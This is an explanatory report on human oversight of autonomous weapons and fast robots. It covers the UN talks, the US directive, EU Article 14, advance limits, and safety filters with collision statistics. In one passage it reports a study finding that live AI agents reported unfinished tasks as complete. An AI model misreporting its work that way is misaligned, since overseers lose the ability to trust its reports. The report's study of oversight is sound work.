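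Fast defensive weapons are the main evidence that meaningful human control cannot mean approving each engagement. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 states with human-supervised weapons that defend ships, vehicles or bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and can turn it off if the situation changes, but they do not approve each target. These systems have operated for decades without serious dispute about their legality, and Horowitz and Scharre argue that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that would prohibit them.

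Crews rely on automation because of the number of targets as well as their speed. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the gun has to open fire before the missile is within 2 kilometres. The crew has about 13 seconds to assess the missile and approve fire, which may be enough. If six missiles arrive together, one operator has about 2.2 seconds for each, which is probably too little to approve fire at them all. Drivers took longer, 2.7 seconds on average, just to take over an automated car.

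In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants autonomous weapons banned, wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx ship gun seem to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits in relatively controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and let a human override them.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote this passage to disagree with it. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examined how people and machines worked together in systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that human control over such systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and each new automated function has left operators less to decide.

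Their history of air defence supports the second point. Naval gunners in the Second World War tracked enemy aircraft by hand, with sights that corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then left less time to respond. After Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with missiles in 1967, the United States developed the Phalanx, and its makers had produced more than 850 by 2017. At each stage, armed forces gave more of the work to machines because the threat had become faster. They did not publicly debate how much control an operator should keep.

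For Bode and Watts, this undermines the argument from precedent. Decades of use have created an unspoken norm that makes a small role for the operator seem appropriate. If negotiators define meaningful control to fit existing weapons, they adopt that norm without examining it. States may have been silent about air defence only because nobody asked whether such a small role was acceptable.

Bode and Watts examine incidents including the destruction of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They also cover the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war, killing the pilots. They conclude that operators of such systems are unintentionally "set up to fail", because their job is small but impossibly complex.

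Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control over specific targeting decisions. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need to understand the situation sufficiently and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. Finally, they should be able to abort the use of force. Bode and Watts want international law to make these conditions firm requirements, and they give more weight to human judgement when force is used than to limits on the weapon or its surroundings.

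Bode and Watts are right that states' acceptance of supervision does not prove it is meaningful. But their criticism does not show that approving each engagement would restore control. They also observe that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, a requirement to approve each attack can become, in practice, a brief chance to veto it. An operator with two seconds per missile would be much like the person with the light bulb. To give that operator a real decision, the navy would have to provide more warning time or accept that some missiles get through.

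The precedent is also narrower than its defenders sometimes suggest. The incidents in the report involve aircraft with people on board, for whom a mistaken identification is fatal, while an incoming missile carries nobody. A gun that can fire only at objects with the speed and path of a missile leaves its operator fewer judgements to make. That argument does not apply to a weapon that searches a town for fighters.

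Even close-in guns do not always stay within these bounds. Bode and Watts note that some can also engage small boats, and that Russia's state arms exporter advertises one gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against exposed troops on the shore. These uses make "defensive ship gun" too broad a category for an exemption, although they do not show that any navy lets the AK-630M-2 select people automatically. The exemption should depend on the targets the weapon can select in its automatic mode.

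Official statements can obscure the difference between approving a weapon's activation and approving each shot. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a human authorises every release of weapons, including those from the Phalanx gun. Horowitz and Scharre say that operators of such systems need not press a button for each target. These statements can both be true if "authorises" means that someone has switched the gun to automatic. A treaty requiring human authorisation would be just as ambiguous unless it said what a person must authorise.

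### The American directive

In 2012, the United States wrote a version of this approach into Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department revised in 2023. The 2012 text requires weapons to be designed so the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. It uses "judgment" where campaigners say "control", and "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation.

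According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the 2012 directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx and Iron Dome fit this definition. The directive allows such weapons, under human supervision, to defend crewed platforms and installations against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers, as long as the weapons do not select humans as targets. An operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.

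The directive therefore requires that a supervisor be able to intervene in time, but not that a person decide on each engagement. When a gun fires at six missiles within seconds, a supervisor may be unable to prevent the first mistaken burst but still able to prevent the next ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the first burst can do, which again favours weapons that can fire only at munitions.

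The 2012 policy allows unsupervised autonomous weapons to apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jamming a radar. It also requires measures before deployment, including tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, safety mechanisms in hardware and software, limits on operating time, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most of the human judgement it requires therefore takes place before the weapon fires.

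High-ranking officials can authorise weapons that fall outside these restrictions, so the directive works as a review procedure rather than a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the policy a good model for other countries' weapons reviews, but they point out that a weapon rejected today could pass after a change of policy. A treaty would be harder to change and would bind more than one country.

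### Where the United Nations talks stand

States have discussed such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2019, the parties' group of governmental experts affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The group added that states still had to clarify what type and degree of human involvement this requires.

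On 4 September 2026, the experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to use the elements as the basis for a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

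In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. But the General Assembly cannot impose a treaty on unwilling states, and the convention's parties still had to agree among themselves.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference and finished early on 21 November, after talking through the night. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's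 *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the parties replaced it with "develop".

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

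The main parties want different things from the next two years:

- The United States opposed a binding agreement. Its own directive already accepts supervised defensive weapons and leaves the level of human judgement flexible.
- Russia also opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that it actively obstructed stricter limits and drew out the talks.
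- The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest.
- Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others. It called the new mandate "watered-down".

The ICRC and the campaigners do not ask for a human to approve each shot at an incoming missile. An earlier ICRC proposal had the same two bans, and Amoroso and Tamburrini read it as allowing supervised autonomy against objects but no autonomy against people. In effect, a human would have to choose each target when a weapon is aimed at people. The 2012 American policy also kept supervised weapons from selecting humans as targets, although officials could make exceptions. The two sides are thus closer on defensive guns than the treaty dispute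 suggests. They disagree more about whether the limits should bind every state and who should be able to waive them.

New rules, if any, may not arrive before 2028 and may not be binding. Until then, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, including the duty to call off an attack when the target turns out not to be military. A commander who sends a weapon to search for radars for nine hours must either have some way to learn that one of them is now beside a school or choose a shorter flight.

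## Can limits set in advance count as human oversight?

Limits set in advance can serve as part of human oversight, but under Article 14 they cannot replace a person who can watch the robot and stop it. Even when nobody can review each action, people can decide beforehand where, when, how fast and for what purpose the robot may act. A hospital that caps its robot's arm at 8 centimetres per second near patients makes one decision that applies to all 28.8 million joint commands in a shift. Scholars disagree about whether that decision is oversight or only good safety engineering.

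### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and Laux call human involvement "anticipatory" when a person shapes what a system may do before it acts and does not monitor it while it runs. In their example of a self-driving car, nobody can correct an emergency stop as it happens, but someone who adjusts the distance at which the brakes trigger influences every later stop. Every engineer influences later behaviour in some way, so Baum and Laux add conditions to separate anticipatory involvement from ordinary design. The choice must concern a system already in operation and fit a particular place of use, and people must be able to revise it once they have seen how the system behaves. Under these conditions, a speed cap that a hospital sets for its own wards and reconsiders every month could be anticipatory involvement, while a cap that the manufacturer fixes permanently is design.

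Baum and colleagues, whose AI secretary turned away the students, develop the idea into a full account for software agents. They define anticipatory oversight as oversight that a person exercises before the agent acts, by specifying a "normative agenda" and refining it over time. The agenda is a written statement of what the agent is for and what it must respect. It has four kinds of content, which for the hospital robot might look like this:

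- Purposes: scan the patients on today's list, urgent cases first.
- Authorisation boundaries: stay on the ward, and never touch a patient's face.
- Considerations to weigh where the rules run out: a patient's comfort matters more than finishing on time.
- Escalation triggers: stop and call a nurse if the patient pushes against the arm.

Oversight then runs in a cycle. Someone writes the agenda, perhaps after testing a draft in simulation. The robot's training, restrictions inside its software and barriers outside the software keep it within the agenda as it works. Afterwards the hospital compares the records with the agenda and revises whatever proved too loose, too strict or incomplete. This review can reveal patterns that no single action shows. For example, the robot might keep leaving restless patients until last, each time for a sensible reason.

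The cycle works only if the system supports it, so Baum and colleagues set three design conditions. "Articulability" means that people can express the agenda as reasons, which may conflict and have exceptions, rather than only as a closed list of rules. "Inspectability" means that a person can compare the system's conduct with the agenda. Producing more justifications than anyone could read would not meet this condition. "Modifiability" means that revisions reach the running system reliably and soon, without a full retraining each time.

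The hospital robot would meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Changing a speed cap could take a minute. The 1.44 million policy outputs in a shift would need heavy condensing before anyone could inspect them. Articulability is the hardest condition to meet, because a set of caps and forbidden zones is a closed list of rules, which Baum and colleagues reject. A policy that turns camera images into joint targets also has no obvious way to weigh comfort against the schedule.

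Baum and colleagues match their conditions to the abilities in Article 14(4):

| Design condition | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|
| Inspectability | (a) Understand and monitor the system |
| Articulability | (c) Interpret its output |
| Modifiability, together with the restrictions and barriers | (d) Not use or override it, and (e) intervene or stop it |

Baum and colleagues match nothing to ability (b), awareness of automation bias. Their match with (a) is convincing, since a slow drift in the robot's behaviour would show up only across many records. The match with (d) and (e) is weaker, because a revised agenda changes the robot's later behaviour, while those abilities concern a particular situation and a robot that is already moving. To cover (d) and (e), they rely on tripwires and hand-offs that bring a person back in during the run. Their scheme fits Article 14 because it includes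 live intervention, and they present it as a complement to that intervention.

The account also assumes one person in charge, and Baum and colleagues say extending it to an institution would take further work. A hospital using robots would have to decide who writes the agenda and who may change it.

Their view of responsibility carries over more easily. Whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm within the scope of their role, even if they did nothing wrong. Answering means explaining and justifying, and blame follows only if the explanation fails. The provider must also answer if the software could not carry out a sound agenda or the robot violated it. After an injury, the people who chose the arm's speed would have to answer first, rather than the nurse who had half a second to react.

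Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions. They cite a study of live agents that catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They want deployment of a high-risk agent deferred if it cannot meet the conditions, but leave open whether deploying it anyway would also breach Article 14.

### Advance control directives for weapons

Military commanders face the same problem when a weapon acts too fast to follow or is out of contact. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept once they can no longer decide.

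The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it covers, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify what records the system must keep, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised.

Most of the work comes before the commander signs. A team that includes lawyers, engineers and simulation experts runs the system through simulated scenarios at a speed people can follow. The team slows down the simulation of a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that the commander can examine each decision, and speeds up that of an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. This is a clever answer to the problem of speed because it lets a person judge individual choices, though only simulated ones.

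Devitt also sets conditions for the commander, who must decide freely, know the relevant facts and be able to reason about probabilities and hypothetical situations. A commander given only facts selected to suit somebody's agenda could not be morally responsible for what followed, just as a patient's directive loses force if doctors misled the patient.

Devitt admits that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence shows no link between the directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few plans anticipate the choices that arise. Devitt argues that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind.

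That reply accounts for the machine's behaviour but not for changes in its surroundings. A weapon can follow its directive exactly and still destroy a radar that has moved next to a school since launch. The comparison with medicine also fails because a patient consents to their own treatment, while a commander authorises force against people who have not consented.

Devitt argues that if a state has justified an autonomous weapon in a particular case, it should set out the justification in a directive, but does not claim that the directive makes the weapon acceptable. Devitt also prefers the term human "command", which keeps someone responsible without constant direct control. A directive supports command well because it records who authorised what. It amounts to control only if its limits on area and time are tight enough for the commander's information to remain true until the weapon has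 finished.

### Bounded autonomy

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses robots and other AI in critical infrastructure, from power grids to hospitals. Sharma and Pursiainen use "bounded autonomy" to mean that a system acts by itself within limits, under a degree of oversight that depends on the function. Besides humans in and on the loop, they describe full automation, which runs without routine human intervention, and "human in command", where people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling someone in.

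They accept full automation for routine operation and for immediate physical stabilisation, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. They require the system to stay within predefined safety constraints, have a fallback and be safe by design. More generally, they accept greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time, and where people keep authority over decisions with serious consequences.

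The hospital robot's joint loop passes this test because it only keeps the arm on its commanded course. The policy above it passes only if the arm is slow enough for someone to interrupt. One criterion needs care, because Sharma and Pursiainen say that full automation may suit tasks that are low-risk *or* time-critical, and some tasks are both urgent and dangerous. For those tasks, urgency shows only that a person cannot help, so the case for letting the machine act depends entirely on the evidence that its design is safe.

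Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a human in the loop by default for health care robots, including delivery robots. A person cannot approve motor commands issued every few milliseconds, so the recommendation has to apply to tasks, for example by having a nurse confirm each scan. This is workable because they allow several modes of oversight to run side by side in one system.

They also acknowledge that limits cannot cover every risk, because some risks are beyond anyone's imagination, and they do not expect better technology to change that. A system without adequate rules for its conditions may freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They therefore put a human in command during crises. That person must be able to rewrite the limits on the spot, because limits written beforehand are least likely to fit in a crisis. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test how well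 any of the four modes performs.

### How far a limit can replace a decision

For the speed of the hospital robot's arm, a limit can replace nearly every decision. The earlier timings, with a nurse who needs one second to respond, give a simple rule:

*highest speed = distance to the nearest person ÷ 1.25 seconds*

At 10 centimetres from a patient, this gives the hospital's cap of 8 centimetres per second. Whoever chooses the 1.25 seconds has decided that the nurse must always have time to stop the arm. (The rule assumes that people stand still, so the hospital needs a larger margin if they may move towards the arm.)

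A nurse who approved each movement could add little to this rule, because the danger of a blow depends mainly on speed and distance, which a machine can measure. The rule also applies equally to a visitor who leans over the bed and a colleague who bends down for a pen, without having to list such situations, as long as the sensors detect the person and a system beneath the policy enforces the cap.

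Suppose the hospital gives the robot a second job, handing out medicines. No cap on movement can keep the robot from handing over the wrong medicine, because its arm follows the same path, at the same speed and with the same force, whether the tablet is right or wrong.

The hospital can also set another kind of limit, such as allowing a hand-over only when the code on the packet matches the prescription and the patient's wristband, or keeping the most dangerous drugs out of the robot. These limits catch mix-ups, but they don't stop the robot from handing over a dose that was right yesterday but is dangerous today because the patient's kidneys are failing, or a tablet that the patient says she has already taken. The instruction concerns what is right for this patient now, and the robot can only check conditions that somebody chose earlier as a substitute for that judgment.

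| Instruction | Limit a machine can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do not strike anyone hard | Speed cap that falls with distance | Whether this patient needs a wider margin |
| Stay on the ward | Boundary on the robot's map | Whether an emergency justifies an exception |
| Do not scan a patient who refuses | No scan without a nurse's confirmation | Whether the patient has refused |
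| Do not hand over the wrong medicine | Packet, prescription and wristband match | Whether the prescription is still right |

In a hospital, the decisions that limits handle badly tend to be slow ones, such as whether to give a patient a tablet, which can wait a minute for a nurse. Commands to a robot's joints cannot wait at all. The hospital can therefore use limits to control the joint commands and keep human approval for decisions that need judgement.

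A weapon that searches for targets is a harder case, because whether a target is still military may have to be decided as quickly as the weapon moves. Limits set in advance can then only make that decision less likely to be needed, for instance by confining the weapon to the open sea.

### Are limits oversight or only risk control?

The textual case for counting limits as oversight rests on two passages, and both give it only partial support. Recital 73 mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but it asks for them in addition to a system that responds to its human operator, not in place of one. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, but these need not be limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into a checklist for companies, gives the example of mandatory human intervention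 steps, and a stop button would also be a built-in measure.

A better argument is that a person who sets a limit in advance can decide more carefully. The decision covers a whole class of actions, and there is time to study the evidence and ask colleagues. A nurse with one second to respond has no time to deliberate, and Devitt points out that training can speed up practised reactions but not careful deliberation. A speed cap also works the same way throughout an eight-hour shift, while a person's attention can fade. If the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, the decision to set a limit should carry some weight. Article 14 does give it weight, because it requires oversight to match the risk.

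The simplest objection is that Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, and a limit is set beforehand. One possible reply, drawn from Baum and Laux, is that a hospital that revises its caps every month acts within what they call the provider's runtime. But the objection stands, because someone must also be able to override or stop the system in a particular situation, and monthly revisions do not make that possible. Baum and Laux conclude that only a person who monitors in real time can change an individual decision. They also define an overseer as someone in a position to monitor and intervene, which excludes a manager who sets the cap and goes home.

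Another objection is that limits are simply risk control. Article 9 already requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a speed cap also satisfied Article 14, that article would add very little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It describes Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind, and defines oversight as monitoring and intervening. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Europe's standards bodies also cover the two subjects in separate drafts, one on risk management and another on human oversight, logging and transparency.

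The best reply to the objection is that one measure can fulfil two duties. A speed cap that keeps the arm slow enough for a nurse to stop reduces the risk and also lets the nurse intervene in practice. The same is true of other limits that give a person more time or call a person in, but not of weaker motors, which make the robot safer whether or not anyone is watching. The objection therefore shows that not every safety limit counts as oversight, but some limits can still be part of it.

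Critics can also say that nobody foresees every situation. Baum and colleagues answer that an agenda need not be complete, because escalation triggers pass unusual cases to a person and inspection improves the agenda over time. But somebody has to foresee the triggers too, and inspection may reveal a gap only after someone has been injured. This matters less for a speed cap, which requires little foresight, than for a rule about medicines, which requires a lot. The objection still holds wherever a limit replaces judgement.

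The last objection, that the wrong person sets the limit, holds only against limits that nobody at the hospital can change. An engineer who chose the cap at the factory two years ago is not one of the overseers whom the hospital must assign under Article 26, but the hospital can set limits itself. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing software agents, turns the power to override into a condition that software checks before each action. In its example, the organisation that uses the agent consults its lawyers and the responsible manager, then sets a threshold of €50,000 and a window of 600 seconds. A hospital could choose its robot's caps in the same way.

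Letting the hospital choose creates a legal risk, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by planning for the hospital's adjustment in its own assessment, for instance by allowing any speed cap up to 8 centimetres per second near patients.

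Even when the right people set the limits, doing so can become a formality. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records look like control whether or not anyone exercises it, and that their framework makes this illusion easier to spot but does not prevent it. Limits left unchanged for two years in a hospital whose wards and patients have changed would be a bad sign.

### How limits, supervision and review divide the work

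Advance limits suit things that are too fast for a person to supervise and easy to measure, such as speed, force and position. Live supervision suits problems particular to the situation, such as a patient who is in pain or a prescription that no longer fits. Reviewers can later look for patterns across many shifts and correct the limits. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide the work between overseers who step in during operation and developers who watch for drift and retrain the system, with compliance officers as a further layer. When they applied their scheme to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would blur between the two. The hospital should therefore name who sets the limits, who watches the arm and who reads the records.

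Of the three, live supervision is essential under Article 14, because a person can override or stop a robot only while it is running. How closely someone must watch depends on the risk. If the limits make injury very unlikely, a nurse elsewhere on the ward who answers the robot's alarms might be enough. Later review helps people understand the robot and notice anomalies, but it comes too late to stop a movement.

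Article 14 does not mention speed limits, but live supervision of a fast robot depends on them. Without a speed limit, the nurse could not stop the hospital robot's arm in time, so a manufacturer that sold the robot without one would probably breach the article.

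## How do automatic guards and stop controls work, and where do they fail?

An automatic guard enforces operating limits at machine speed, separately from the robot's main controller. It may slow the arm as a person approaches, limit the force of contact, or change a dangerous command before it reaches the motors. In recent experiments with robots trained with machine learning, guards prevented more than half of collisions. But guards depend on sensors that can be wrong, and they protect only against dangers that somebody specified. A stop control lets a person deal with some of the other dangers, as long as the robot can stop without causing harm.

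### Separation monitoring

Separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot as a person comes closer. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot cell in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed while the outer zone, the warning field, is empty. It slows steadily as a person approaches through that zone and stops when they reach the inner zone, the protective field. If the zones begin 2 metres and 1 metre from the arm, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

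The protective field must be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the minimum distance as a sum:

*S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r*

The table defines each term and works out two cases. The small-arm case uses the values in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), where the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and the person at 0.8. The other case uses the example robot from earlier, which moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly in 0.3 seconds. A picker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed Parma, Tonola and colleagues assume in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). The last three allowances are the same in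 both cases.

| Term | Meaning | Small arm | Example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 18.4 cm | 64 cm |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 2.4 cm | 10 cm |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 2.3 cm | 15 cm |
| C | Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 2 cm | 2 cm |
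| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| S_p | Protective distance | 35.1 cm | 101 cm |

In the earlier calculation, an automatic sensor stop needed only 25 centimetres because the picker stood still. For a walking picker it needs about a metre, and the picker's movement accounts for nearly two thirds of that. Faster electronics would not help much, because even a guard that reacted instantly would need 75 centimetres.

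Engineers can also solve the formula for speed to find how fast the robot may approach a person at a given distance. With the settings that Parma and colleagues chose, an industrial arm may approach at 1.4 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 0.56 metres per second from 1 metre, but it must almost stand still at half a metre. In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm under this rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed only 41 laps of its route. The slowdown would be much smaller in a warehouse where people rarely come near the robot.

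The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of the 2016 specification. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the distance formulas are now in a normative annex to Part 2, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply. But Part 1 excludes medical robots and applications on mobile platforms, so it does not fully cover the example robot in either workplace. The manufacturer can still use the formulas, but needs other standards for the wheeled base and the medical functions.

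### Force and power limiting

Separation monitoring cannot help when a robot has to touch someone. Force and power limiting allows contact but keeps it below the threshold for injury. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the designer converts the greatest permitted force on a part of the body into an energy limit, and the energy limit into a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

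*v_max = F_max ÷ √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/m_h + 1/m_r*

Here F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the effective masses of the body part (m_h) and the robot (m_r). If the limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, m_h is 40 kilograms and m_r is 10 kilograms, the combined mass is 8 kilograms. The arm may then touch the person at up to 0.34 metres per second, though a heavier arm would have to move more slowly.

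The formula describes a brief blow after which the body can move away. It does not cover an arm that pins a hand against a shelf and keeps pushing, so the robot also needs a torque limit or a contact sensor. The shape of the tool also matters, because a force that is harmless through a padded gripper could drive a needle deep into the skin. This is one reason ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force.

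### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command from the policy before it reaches the motors. If a command would take the robot out of the permitted set of states, the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps the robot within that set. Unlike a simple speed limit, the filter can steer the arm around a person instead of only slowing it.

Many recent filters use a control barrier function, *h*. This is a quantity that is positive while the robot is safely within its limits and zero at the boundary. The filter only passes commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

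*dh/dt ≥ −α × h*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Suppose the example arm must stay at least 0.2 metres from people, so that *h* = distance − 0.2 metres, and α is 2 per second. When a person is 0.5 metres away, *h* is 0.3 metres and may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. If the person is standing still and the policy commands the arm to approach at 1 metre per second, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 metres per second. It need not change any sideways motion.

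| Distance to the person | *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 m | −0.05 m | The arm must retreat at 0.1 m/s |

The permitted speed falls as the remaining distance shrinks, so in theory the arm never crosses the boundary. The permitted speed also depends on the person's movement. If the person in the example walks towards the arm at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, the arm must retreat at 0.4 metres per second to meet the condition.

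A larger α lets the robot work faster near people but makes it brake later and harder. If α is 2, an arm moving at 1 metre per second must slow at 2 metres per second squared to follow the curve, which is within the example arm's limit of 3.3. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) sets α to 10, which would require the same arm to slow at 10 metres per second squared. Designers therefore need to know how hard the robot can brake before they choose α.

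The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot starts in a safe state, has exact data on where everything is, moves as commanded, and always has a permitted command available. Agarwal acknowledges that a real system only approximates these conditions, and presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

Parma and colleagues make a bolder claim, that their filter "mathematically guarantees safety". It applies the separation rule as a barrier condition and uses the person's measured acceleration instead of assuming a constant approach speed. But in a test on a real arm, a person sometimes approached so fast that the arm could not reverse in time and was still moving towards them inside the minimum distance.

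The filter did make the robot far more productive. In simulation, an arm that could dodge freely completed 994 laps, compared with 41 under the simple speed rule, but it reached only 63% of its planned points and swung into the person's workspace. When the researchers confined the arm to a band around its planned path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. A guard that moves a robot out of one person's way therefore needs information about what else is nearby.

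### Switching to a simpler controller

Sometimes no permitted command exists, for instance when people approach from both sides. Parma and colleagues then make the arm brake as hard as it can. Their filter also missed its deadline of 2 milliseconds per command in 0.0004% of cycles, which at 500 cycles a second is about once every eight minutes. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command.

A more general solution is to switch from the learned policy to a simple controller that engineers have verified. The simple controller may only slow down and hold position, which makes it much easier to check than a neural network. A monitor triggers the switch, and must do so while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. The example arm needs 25 centimetres to stop from full speed, so switching when it is 20 centimetres from a patient would be too late.

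### How well do filters work on learned robots?

Three recent projects added safety filters to π0.5 without retraining it. This model turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that keeps the robot's gripper away from one obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks an obstacle as it moves. All three projects tested their filters in simulated scenes where the arm had to move everyday objects without disturbing an obstacle.

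| Filter | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the scenes and the definitions of a collision differ. Agarwal counts a run as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. If we count only runs with recorded contact between robot and obstacle, the collision rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%.

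A filter that prevents more collisions does not always help a robot complete more tasks safely. When Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS under their own rules, it had about three times as many collisions as their filter. Yet the robot completed tasks without a collision about equally often, in 54.4% of runs with AEGIS and 52.1% with their filter. Their filter was stricter and more often left the robot unable to finish. In one group of tasks, it cut the completion rate from 49.5% to 39%, partly because the policy kept directing the robot toward objects that the filter would not let it touch.

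Filters can also disrupt the policy they protect. In *VLSA*, avoiding an obstacle sometimes took the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. Agarwal found that the share of runs that avoided a stationary obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Near a patient, it is much better for a robot to get stuck than to hit someone, but somebody then has to free it.

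Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs when it protected both the arm and the object in its gripper, but in only 76.7% when it protected the arm alone. In the warehouse, a picker may be more likely to be hit by the box than by the arm, so a guard that protects only the arm would miss much of the danger.

Tests on real arms are still small. In Agarwal's experiment, the arm touched a bottle or box in 3 of 16 runs with the filter, compared with 11 of 16 without it, but it completed 11 tasks rather than 13. Wilkinson and colleagues showed an arm twice moving a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. Their policy produced a new chunk of motion 10 times a second, but the filter ran 150 times a second with fresh sensor data, so it could react in the middle of a chunk, which the policy alone could not.

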